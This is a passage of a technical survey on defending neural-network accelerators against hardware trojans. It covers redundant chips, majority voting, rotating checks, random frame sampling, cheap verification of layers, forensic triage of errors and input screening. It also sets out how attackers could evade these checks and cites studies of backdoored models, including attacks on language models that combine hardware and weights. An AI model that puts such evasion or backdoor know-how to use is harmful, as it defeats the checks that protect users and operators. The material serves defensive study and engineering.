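Software on an ordinary processor is often too slow to check every frame. A second accelerator can keep up, and if it comes from an unrelated supplier, an attacker would have to corrupt both chips and make them give the same wrong answer to the same input. A disagreement between two chips shows only that something is wrong, but adding a third lets the system take the majority answer and keep running. This requires about three times as many chips and as much power as a single accelerator would.

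Comparison also requires trojan-free chips to give the same results. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered the accuracy of Warnecke and colleagues' road-sign network by 2.94 percentage points, so an 8-bit chip and a full-precision chip would disagree on at least that share of road-sign pictures. On one camera that is about 76,000 frames a day, and a real attack would go unnoticed among them. Both chips therefore need the same number format. Even then, different rounding can make them choose differently between two nearly equal scores, as it did for the GPUs in Möller and colleagues' experiments.

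Accelerators from two brands may not be independent designs, because both suppliers may have bought the same IP block or used the same foundry. Dividing one network among several suppliers, as in the FeSHI attack by Odetola and colleagues, doesn't allow comparison, because each supplier handles a different part of the network.

### Altering one element at a time

The copies being compared can also be on a single chip. Copying the whole accelerator takes a lot of extra hardware, so Sun and colleagues first measured where one altered processing element does the most harm. They tested three compact networks for small devices, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet, on grayscale images of German road signs. One dataset had ten kinds of speed-limit sign and 180 test images, and the other had all 43 kinds of sign and 12,630 test images.

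Most layers had 16 processing elements, of which four handled the centre of the picture, where the sign usually is, and 12 handled the edges. The researchers altered one element at a time and counted the pictures misclassified while the trojan was active. Each result is an average over three trained networks, and the table gives the range across the three network types and both sets of signs.

| Location of the altered element | Pictures misclassified |
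|---|---|
| No active trojan | 4% to 9% |
| Convolution | 4% to 14% |
| Batch normalisation | 5% to 11% |
| Fully connected layer | 5% to 9% |
| Max pooling, edges | 8% to 12% |
| Max pooling, centre | 16% to 35% |
| ReLU6, edges | 68% to 73% |
| ReLU6, centre | 73% to 91% |
| Final classification | 100% |

ReLU6 limits each value to between 0 and 6, and max pooling keeps the largest value in a small neighborhood. Most of the convolution results were within three percentage points of normal. The largest increase, from 9% to 14%, came from the set with only 180 test pictures.

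The payloads differed between layers, however, so the table's ranking reflects the payload as much as the layer. In the convolution elements, the trojan only switched a multiplier to a less precise mode. In ReLU6 it let through values outside the limits, and in max pooling it passed on the smallest value instead of the largest. The final classification element uses the same circuit as max pooling, so its trojan presumably picked the class with the lowest score, which is almost never the right one.

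A more damaging payload could make convolution look much more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues made their digit recognizer almost useless by feeding wrong data into its convolution circuit, although their trojan interfered with more than one element.

### Three votes or a rotating check

Sun and colleagues then designed two defenses for the layers that had done worst. Selective triplication builds three copies of every ReLU6 element, the final classification element and the max-pooling elements for the centre of the picture. A small circuit called a voter passes on whichever result at least two copies produce, so an incorrect result from one altered copy is discarded immediately.

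The rotating check adds only two checking elements and one backup for each type of element. In each clock cycle, the checking elements repeat the work of one regular element, and a voter compares the three results. If the regular element's result differs from the majority, the controller replaces that element with the backup. The check then moves to the next element. A full round takes 148 cycles for ShuffleNetV2, 116 for MobileNetV2 and 52 for GhostNet. At 100 million cycles a second, the longest round takes about 1.5 microseconds.

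| | No protection | Selective triplication | Rotating check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures misclassified under the worst single trojan | 100% | 9% to 14% | 5% to 14% |
| Added circuit area | None | 6% to 10% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Delay before correction | No correction | None | Up to one round, 52 to 148 cycles |

The area figures come from designs prepared for an FPGA, while the error figures come from simulation. Both defenses add little area because the elements they protect contain no multipliers, which take up most of the space. By contrast, Sun and colleagues report that protecting every element by majority vote adds about 99% to the area. That looks like the area of one extra copy of everything, whereas three full copies would add nearly 200%.

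The remaining errors are weak evidence of how well the voting works, because for all seven combinations of network and sign set they equal the highest error rate that the earlier experiment found among the unprotected elements. The calculation therefore assumes that the attacker moves to the weakest unprotected element but uses the same payload there. After the rotating check has covered ReLU6, pooling and classification, that element is a convolution or batch-normalisation element with a slightly less precise multiplier. An attacker with a stronger payload for those elements could do more damage than the table shows.

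Selective protection is better suited to accidental errors than to attacks. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) inject random errors to estimate which feature maps are most vulnerable, then protect those first. They find that resilience grows faster than the added computation. Random errors still strike the protected parts as often as before, but an attacker who knows the protection plan can avoid those parts. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* analyzes which parameters are most sensitive, and this analysis can guide either an attacker or a defender.

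Extending the rotating check to convolution might take little extra hardware. In the earlier example of an array with 256 processing elements, three more would add about 1.2% to the array. The checking elements would also need each regular element's running total, because a convolution result builds up over many multiplications.

### When the copies agree on a wrong answer

The two defenses assume an attacker at the integration stage or the foundry who can alter a single element. If an attacker can alter k copies, the voter needs 2k + 1 results to guarantee a correct majority, or five results for two altered copies. Sun and colleagues leave out attacks by the IP supplier and advise buying only from trustworthy companies.

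That exclusion matters a great deal because a trojan in the RTL for a processing element is in every copy. The three copies in a triplicated element receive the same inputs, so they all produce the same wrong answer and the vote passes it. The rotating check has the same problem with combinational triggers. It might do better against a sequential trigger, because the checking elements move around and so have a different input history. The trojan may then be active in the regular element but dormant in the other two.

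Copies can also agree on a wrong result because they all received the same bad data. The memory-controller trojan that writes zeros corrupts a feature map before any processing element reads it, so three trojan-free ReLU6 circuits will all process the same zeros. A second chip or a software model avoids this only if it receives the camera image and the weights by a separate route.

| What repeats the computation | One element altered at the foundry | Trojan in the design of every element | Trojan in the memory controller |
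|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on the same chip | Mismatch | Copies agree | Copies agree |
| Second chip of the same design | Mismatch only if the foundry left that chip clean | Chips agree | Chips agree |
| Another supplier's chip | Mismatch | Mismatch, unless both use the same block | Mismatch, unless both use the same block |
| Independent software on another processor | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

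An attacker might alter the voter instead. Selective triplication then fails, because the next layer receives whatever the voter passes on. With the rotating check, a bad voter makes a healthy element look faulty, and the controller replaces that element with a backup that also works. Sun and colleagues conclude that such an attack has no serious effect. But each type of element has only one backup, and the first false alarm would use it up.

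The rotating check can also miss a short payload that acts between checks. ShuffleNetV2 has 144 ReLU6 elements and the check examines one per cycle, so it has about a 1 in 144 chance of catching an error that lasts a single cycle. Such a short error would often be harmless. In the first layer of the stop-sign network, 16 elements would each process 1,024 values per picture, so a payload that corrupted all the values in one element would be checked about seven times. In the final classification element, however, one wrong comparison can change the answer. A designer could triplicate that element and use the rotating check for the rest.

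Comparing results cannot detect a trojan that doesn't change them. Chen and colleagues' trojan, for example, leaks weights without affecting the results, so every vote would be unanimous and correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Lee and colleagues suggest combining output checks with measurements of physical effects such as power consumption, but a small leak may be as hard to measure as the small trojans discussed earlier.

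### Checking only some of the frames

Suppose the trusted processor is 100 times slower than the accelerator. It can then repeat only one frame in 100. If the system compares a random fraction q of all frames, and the payload changes the answer on m frames, the chance of catching at least one wrong answer is

1 − (1 − q)^m

The rarity of the trigger doesn't appear in this formula, but it determines how many chances the defender gets. The next table covers one wrong frame, an attack that lasts for the 60 frames in which a stop sign is visible, and accidental firings across 10,000 cameras. In the last column, the trigger fires on one frame in a billion, or about 26 times a day across all the cameras, and each firing spoils one frame.

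| Share of frames compared | Chance of catching one wrong frame | Chance of catching a 60-frame attack | Average wait to catch an accidental firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 hour |
| 10% | 10% | 99.8% | 9 hours |
| 1% | 1% | 45% | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 39 days |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way for a manufacturer with many cameras to discover a trojan that sometimes fires by accident, but it protects a single car much less well. At a 1% sampling rate, the attack on the stop sign goes unnoticed more than half the time, and even a successful comparison may come too late for the car to stop. If the trigger fires by accident on one frame in 10¹³, about once a year across all the cameras, the manufacturer would wait about a century to detect the trojan at that rate, and the attacker would probably use the trigger before then.

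A system that compares frames 1, 11, 21 and so on will never catch a trojan that acts on frames 5, 10, 15 and so on. Choosing frames at random avoids this. The system should also store the frames briefly and choose among them after the accelerator has produced its results, since a trojan that could detect an upcoming check could stay dormant for it. A car could use more of its checks on results with serious consequences, such as those that would let it enter a junction without stopping.

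### Checking a layer without repeating it

Some mathematical checks cost much less than a full repetition, so a slower processor can apply them to every frame. A convolution layer can be written as a matrix multiplication, Y = XW. For the first layer of the stop-sign network, X holds the 27 pixel values under the filter at each of 1,024 positions, W holds the weights of the 16 filters, and Y holds the 16,384 results before the constants and ReLU. The checker picks a secret list r of 16 random numbers and tests whether

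X(Wr) = Yr

The checker multiplies W by r first, as the brackets indicate, which leaves 27 numbers, so it never has to compute the full product XW. The test takes 44,464 multiplications, about a tenth of the 442,368 needed for the full product. If the checker draws each number in r from 1,000 equally likely values, a wrong Y passes with a probability of at most one in 1,000, whatever the trigger was. Repeating the test with a fresh r reduces that limit to one in a million.

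In *Slalom*, a protected processor hands work to a faster, untrusted device, building on an efficient scheme for outsourcing matrix multiplication. *SafetyNets*, by Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, uses a related approach in which an untrusted server proves to its client that it ran a network correctly. Lee and colleagues describe SafeTPU, an accelerator that supplies such proofs itself, so an infected chip has a negligible chance of passing all the checks with a wrong result.

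These methods have drawbacks. The test above needs exact whole-number sums, and the accelerator must output each layer's raw results, which takes time and memory traffic. The trusted processor must also have its own copy of the image and weights, and must either perform steps such as ReLU itself or check them another way. *SafetyNets* reports low overhead for both the side that computes and the side that checks, but Ghodsi and colleagues measured it only on networks with three and four layers.

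## Telling a triggered trojan from a harmless rare input

Suppose a car's camera films a stop sign half covered in snow, with a striped awning behind it, and the software misclassifies the sign as "right of way". An engineer has saved the frame and wants to know whether a trojan caused the mistake. Snow can confuse a network even on a chip with no trojan, but the stripes might also have triggered a trojan like the one in the memory controller.

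### What else could have caused the error

Every network makes some mistakes on ordinary pictures. It usually makes them more often on benign rare inputs, such as snow-covered signs if the training data contained little snow. In both cases, as with adversarial examples and backdoors in the weights, the chip runs the network correctly, but the network's answer is wrong.

Other explanations involve the chip. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective processors at Google, distinguishes several kinds of hardware fault. A transient fault occurs when a particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays, flips a bit. A manufacturing defect is permanent but may cause errors only occasionally, and it differs from chip to chip. A design bug is an unintentional mistake in the circuit, so most or all chips in a batch have it.

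The software that runs the network can also be at fault. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reported cases in which software for language models failed without an error message. About 19% came purely from limited numerical precision, and the rest from faults elsewhere in the software.

### One error in 50,000

Even if the chip does contain a trojan, any particular wrong answer probably has another cause. Suppose the trojan fires on one input in a million and always causes an error, while the network itself errs on 5% of inputs. A million inputs then produce

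trojan errors: 1

ordinary errors: about 50,000

so about one error in 50,000 is the trojan's. A camera that records 30 frames a second would produce two or three trojan errors a day among some 130,000 ordinary ones. If only one chip in 1,000 contained such a trojan, the share across all chips would fall to one error in 50 million.

Even when a misread picture looks strange, a trojan may still be an unlikely cause. Suppose that 1% of pictures look strange, that the network misreads 30% of those, and that the trigger appears only in strange pictures. A million inputs would then include 3,000 ordinary errors on strange pictures and one trojan error. The strangeness raises the odds of a trojan about 17-fold, but an ordinary error is still far more likely.

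A reference model that copies the chip's arithmetic helps distinguish a trojan from the network's own mistakes. It repeats all 50,000 of those mistakes, so none of them shows up as a mismatch. An engineer looking for a trojan should therefore start with the inputs on which the chip and the reference disagree.

### Running the image on other machines

The engineer needs the exact numbers the chip received, saved before any video compression, because compression could destroy a trigger that depends on a few pixels. The engineer next checks the weights in memory against the developer's file to find flipped bits and altered weights, and can then run the image again on the suspect chip and on other machines.

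The table shows where the wrong answer should reappear under each explanation. It assumes that all the machines use the developer's weights and that the reference model uses the suspect chip's number format and rounding.

| Explanation | Same chip | Reference model | Other chips of the same design | Chips of a different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error or benign rare input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
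| Adversarial example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Backdoor in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Rounding near a tie | Usually | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| Transient fault | No | No | No | No |
| Manufacturing defect | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Honest bug in the chip's design or software | Usually | No | Usually | Usually not |
| Combinational trojan | Yes | No | Yes, if they all contain it | No, unless they share the infected block |
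| Sequential trojan | Only after the right earlier inputs | No | Only after the right earlier inputs, if they all contain it | No, unless they share the infected block |

If the reference model also outputs "right of way", the engineer can stop suspecting the chip for this frame. If it outputs "stop", the chip or its software has probably made an error, and the engineer can use the remaining columns to narrow down the cause.

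Even two GPUs of the same model can give different results. Möller and colleagues compared an Nvidia A100 with another A100 set up to share its hardware between users, and the two gave identical results for one network but different results for others. Running several images together can also change the order of the additions, so a replay should use the original batch size.

### Changing what the chip receives

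The engineer can also restore the inputs that came before the error, or change the image slightly, for example by shifting it one pixel.

| Explanation | Restoring the earlier inputs | Altering the image slightly | Still easy to confuse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error or benign rare input | No effect | The error may stay or go | Adversarial example |
| Adversarial example | No effect | The error often goes, but a robust sticker may still work | Ordinary error |
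| Backdoor in the weights | No effect | The error stays if the trigger is intact | Adversarial sticker |
| Rounding near a tie | Usually no effect | The error usually goes | Small hardware fault |
| Transient fault | No effect | The error has already gone | Sequential trojan, if the earlier inputs are lost |
| Manufacturing defect | May bring the error back | Unpredictable | Sequential trojan in a few chips |
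| Honest bug | May bring the error back | Depends on the bug | Trojan |
| Combinational trojan | No effect | Depends on the trigger | Honest bug |
| Sequential trojan | Brings the error back if the record is complete | Depends on the trigger | Manufacturing defect or honest bug |

Replaying the earlier inputs requires a long recording. At 30 frames a second, uncompressed colour frames of 32 by 32 pixels need about 8 gigabytes a day, and frames of 224 by 224 pixels need about 390 gigabytes. If the trojan delayed its payload for a week, a one-day recording would miss the trigger. The engineer should also restart the chip before the replay so that values left over from other tests don't interfere.

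Changing the image slightly gives clear evidence of whether rounding caused an error. The rounding backdoors built by Möller and colleagues survived input noise of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step in the number format, but success fell rapidly beyond that. For a 32-bit pixel value near 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is roughly 0.0001. One brightness level is about 0.004, so brightening the picture by a single level would probably remove the error.

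For trojans the result is harder to interpret, because one changed pixel can disable a trigger that needs exact values, while the fractal trigger survived blur and rotation. A more useful test is to cover one part of the picture at a time and run each version on both the chip and the reference model. If covering the awning removes the mismatch and covering the sign does not, the awning probably contains the trigger.

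None of these tests can distinguish a trojan from an accidental design bug. A multiplier that gives the wrong result for one rare pair of numbers effectively has a trigger and a payload, even if nobody intended them. Someone has to inspect the circuit to tell the two apart. A missing connection in an adder looks like a mistake, but circuitry that compares passing data with a value found nowhere in the specification is much harder to explain as one.

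### When two correct chips disagree

A mismatch between two machines' outputs can be harmless if the machines round differently. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, using two software libraries. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the libraries' outputs differed for all 1,000 test images, but the predicted labels always matched. With 8-bit numbers, the outputs were identical to the last bit between the libraries and across four Raspberry Pi versions.

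They found the same agreement in two larger 8-bit networks, each tested on 500 photographs with two kinds of processor. Whole-number sums don't depend on the order of the additions, so different hardware can reach exactly the same result. They describe one exception, an instruction on some x86 processors (the type in most PCs) that caps intermediate sums when they grow too large. A single wrong bit is therefore worth investigating in an 8-bit accelerator whose overflow rules are known, but is usually insignificant in a floating-point comparison between two chip designs.

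The gap between the two highest scores helps to judge whether floating-point rounding could explain a mismatch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that a language model's next word (or part of a word) changes between two GPUs only if the hardware shifts this gap by more than the size of the gap. The same rule applies to classifying road signs. If rounding moves the scores by about 0.001, it can reverse the order of 6.0003 and 6.0001, but not of a 9 for "stop" and a 4 for "right of way".

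How often close calls occur depends on the task. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports no changed answers in trials with two 16-bit formats. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts several protein structures and ranks them, often ranked a different structure first on a Google chip than on an Nvidia GPU. Changing the platform made a difference of 13.3 percentage points, which fell to 0.3 when the main part of the network used 32-bit numbers.

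Differences between long text replies are especially poor evidence of a trojan, because one changed word can alter everything after it. In the language-model study, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic produced different outputs across three types of GPU on at least 31% of the problems. An engineer should compare the scores at the first word that differs, or use software such as the library in *Verde* (2025), which fixes the order of operations so that different hardware can produce identical outputs.

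The score-gap rule applies only if nobody has tampered with the weights. The CertiK backdoor described earlier turned a tiny difference between two machines into completely different replies, so rounding could still cause a large gap if the model came from an untrusted source.

### Defective chips that behave like trojans

Once the engineer has ruled out rounding, the most likely cause of a mismatch is a defect. Some defective chips return wrong results without crashing or reporting a problem, a failure called silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres does this, even though all of them passed the factory's tests. Accelerators that Google knew to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking,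 or about one per chip every 45 days.

By these figures, ten of the 10,000 cameras in the earlier example would have such a chip, and together they would produce an error about every four and a half days. A trojan present in all 10,000 cameras, with a firing rate of 10⁻¹¹ per frame, would cause one about every four days. The manufacturer would therefore learn almost nothing about the cause from the number of errors, but could learn a great deal from which cameras produced them. A second error would come from the same camera as the first about one time in ten if ten defective chips were the cause, but only one time in 10,000 if every camera contained the same trojan and filmed similar scenes.

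Not all cameras film similar scenes, however, and one that faces a striped awning might trigger a trojan repeatedly. If an operator swaps its accelerator with another camera's, errors from a defect should move with the chip, while errors from a trojan present in all the chips should stay with the camera facing the awning. But if a foundry put the trojan in only a few chips, its errors would also move with the chip, and the swap would not distinguish them from a defect's.

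Nobody knows what share of chips contain trojans. Even if one camera in a million had a trojan that fired on one frame in a million, a million cameras would produce two or three such errors a day, compared with about 22 from the 1,000 defective chips. An engineer who finds an unexplained mismatch should suspect a defect first.

Replaying the input often fails to confirm a defect. Vavelidou and colleagues tested more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective, and detected errors in 100. The same instruction with the same inputs could give the right result once and a wrong one later, depending largely on which instructions ran before it. A sequential trojan would produce much the same pattern of errors.

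In a smaller group of servers, researchers ran the failing instructions alone, in a loop, for 100 hours. Only one server made the error again. They also repeated whole programs with fixed inputs on three servers that had failed often. On one, errors took anywhere from seconds to nearly an hour to appear, and the other two produced no errors. These servers used ordinary processors, whose internal state varies more than that of a simple accelerator, so defects in accelerators may be somewhat easier to reproduce.

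Accelerators can also make errors intermittently. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 healthy machines with 15 that had failed a cloud provider's tests. With the order of operations fixed, the healthy machines all gave identical results. Three of the faulty machines made no errors in one set of calculations, and the others often made errors in bursts.

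A trojan and an ordinary hardware fault can produce similar wrong values. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in an Nvidia data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. About 51% had become zero, 1% were infinities or invalid numbers, and 48% were wrong but valid. Zeros were common partly because the output memory initially held zeros and many faults stopped the chip from overwriting them. Still, a trojan that writes zeros into a feature map would produce the same symptom that ordinary faults most often produced in this experiment.

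Two details might help an investigator:

- In the simulated GPU, wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because parallel units share circuitry. The memory-controller trojan zeroes values at random, so its errors would lack this pattern. A trojan in one processing element could easily have it.
- The defects that Vavelidou and colleagues studied mostly affected many different input values. An error that appears for one exact value, every time and on every chip, looks more like a combinational trojan or a design bug.

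Sending the chip back to its maker may not resolve the question. Mitra and colleagues report that when Google returned selected defective chips, the vendors could not reproduce the fault in 36% of them. A vendor would probably also fail to reproduce the fault in a chip with a trojan, and if the attacker worked for the manufacturer, the person writing the report would have the same employer.

### A harmless picture can fire a real trojan

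The origin of a picture does not show whether it triggered a trojan. The shopkeeper who hung the striped awning did not intend an attack, but the stripes may still have triggered the trojan, just as 256 ordinary photographs triggered the basic memory-controller trojan. An attacker's poster can also fail to trigger the trojan while the network misreads the sign for some other reason.

When a trojan fires by accident, it gives the defender a working trigger. Suppose a photo of a striped awning causes an error that recurs when the same frame is run again. The engineer can then photograph awnings with wider, narrower and tilted stripes and compare the chip's output with the reference model's on each. If a trojan is responding to repeated patterns, the chip should give wrong outputs for many of these photos. If only the original frame causes a mismatch, the cause is more likely a trigger that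 requires exact values or a fault that depends on what the chip processed earlier.

### Looking for suspicious inputs

Input screening is meant to detect a trigger before or while the network processes the input. In 2017, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise inputs that did not look like the handwritten digits their network was meant to read. It caught 99.8% of the printed 4s that served as triggers, but it also flagged 12.2% of the handwritten digits. At that rate, a camera would produce more than 300,000 false alarms a day.

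Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues (2020), in *CLEANN*, developed a more elaborate screen for small devices. They designed it for backdoors in the weights, not for trojans in the chip. It works in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into small patches and describes each one as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. Natural pictures are mostly smooth, while many triggers are not.
2. It tries to rebuild each patch from a few entries in a dictionary learned from clean pictures. An ordinary patch comes out nearly right, but a patch containing a trigger usually leaves a larger error.
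3. It marks patches with unusually large errors and suppresses them before the picture reaches the network.
4. It repeats the dictionary check on the network's internal values just before the final layer, to catch triggers such as stickers that look normal in the first check.

Javaheripi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, road signs and faces. It needed between 430 and 2,622 clean, unlabeled pictures. Screening reduced the attacks' success rate on pictures with a trigger from 59–100% to at most 1.7%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most two percentage points.

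The paper does not list measured false-alarm rates but gives an upper limit. If a clean patch causes a false alarm with probability at most a, and a picture has n patches, then

P(false alarm on a clean picture) ≤ 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A 32-by-32 road sign contains 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. To keep false alarms below 1% of pictures, the false-alarm rate per patch, a, must be no more than about 0.016%. Under the paper's formula, which counts every false alarm as a wrong answer, the measured accuracy losses correspond to false alarms on 0% to 2.7% of clean pictures. The real rate may be higher, since the network can often still read a sign after the screen suppresses a small part of it.

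Newer methods rely more on how the network reacts. *DetectViT* (2026), for vision transformers, computes two scores for each image and raises an alarm if either exceeds its limit. The paper also describes rival methods that alter the image and check for suspicious changes in the predicted label. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) found in one test that more than half of the trigger images it missed could not activate the backdoor anyway, so its detection rate understates the protection. In one setting it took over three seconds, which is fine for a saved frame but far too slow for live video.

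*IDEA* (2026) checks the screenshots seen by AI agents that operate a computer. The target was false alarms on 1% of clean steps, and the measured rate was 0.6% to 0.8%, although it reached 2.3% in the worst of the repeated trials. For a camera feed, even 0.6% would mean about 15,600 false alarms a day.

Test conditions can make such rates look better than they would be in use. By default, 5% of the test data for *DetectViT* contained triggers. With that share, if a detector caught 99% of triggers and flagged 1% of clean images, 84% of its alarms would be correct. If one image in a million contained a trigger, about one alarm in 10,000 would be correct.

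### If the trigger looks ordinary

There is still a good case for screening. An attacker who wants to avoid accidental firings needs a trigger that rarely occurs by chance, and the simplest such trigger is a strange picture. False alarms also matter less if an alarm only sends the frame to a slow reference model. If that model can check 1% of frames, random sampling gives a 1% chance of checking a particular trigger frame. A screen that flags 1% of frames, including half of those with triggers, raises that chance to 50%.

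But a rare trigger can look ordinary. A sequence of ordinary digits passes any screen that examines one picture at a time, and a trigger that relies on a rare internal value is no easier to spot. The first feature map of the stop-sign network has 16,384 values, and if each followed a bell curve, about 44 would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean in a typical picture. A trojan may respond to only one of these positions, and the screen could not identify which one.

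Methods that monitor the network's reaction can also miss trojans in the chip, because an edited model like the one in *HAMLOCK* produces little for them to detect on a trusted chip. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* reports that the detector BEAT found nothing in the language-model version of the attack when the infected hardware was inactive. Running these methods on the suspect chip might reveal the reaction, but a trojan there could also alter the data they examine.

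An alarm is also weak evidence about the cause of an error. The snow makes the stop sign unusual whether or not the chip contains a trojan, so a screen would probably flag the frame either way. Screening is most useful for choosing which frames to save, and a comparison with the reference model is then needed to determine whether the chip was at fault. Some randomly chosen frames should also go to the reference model, because an attacker who knows how the screen works can choose a trigger that it doesn't flag.
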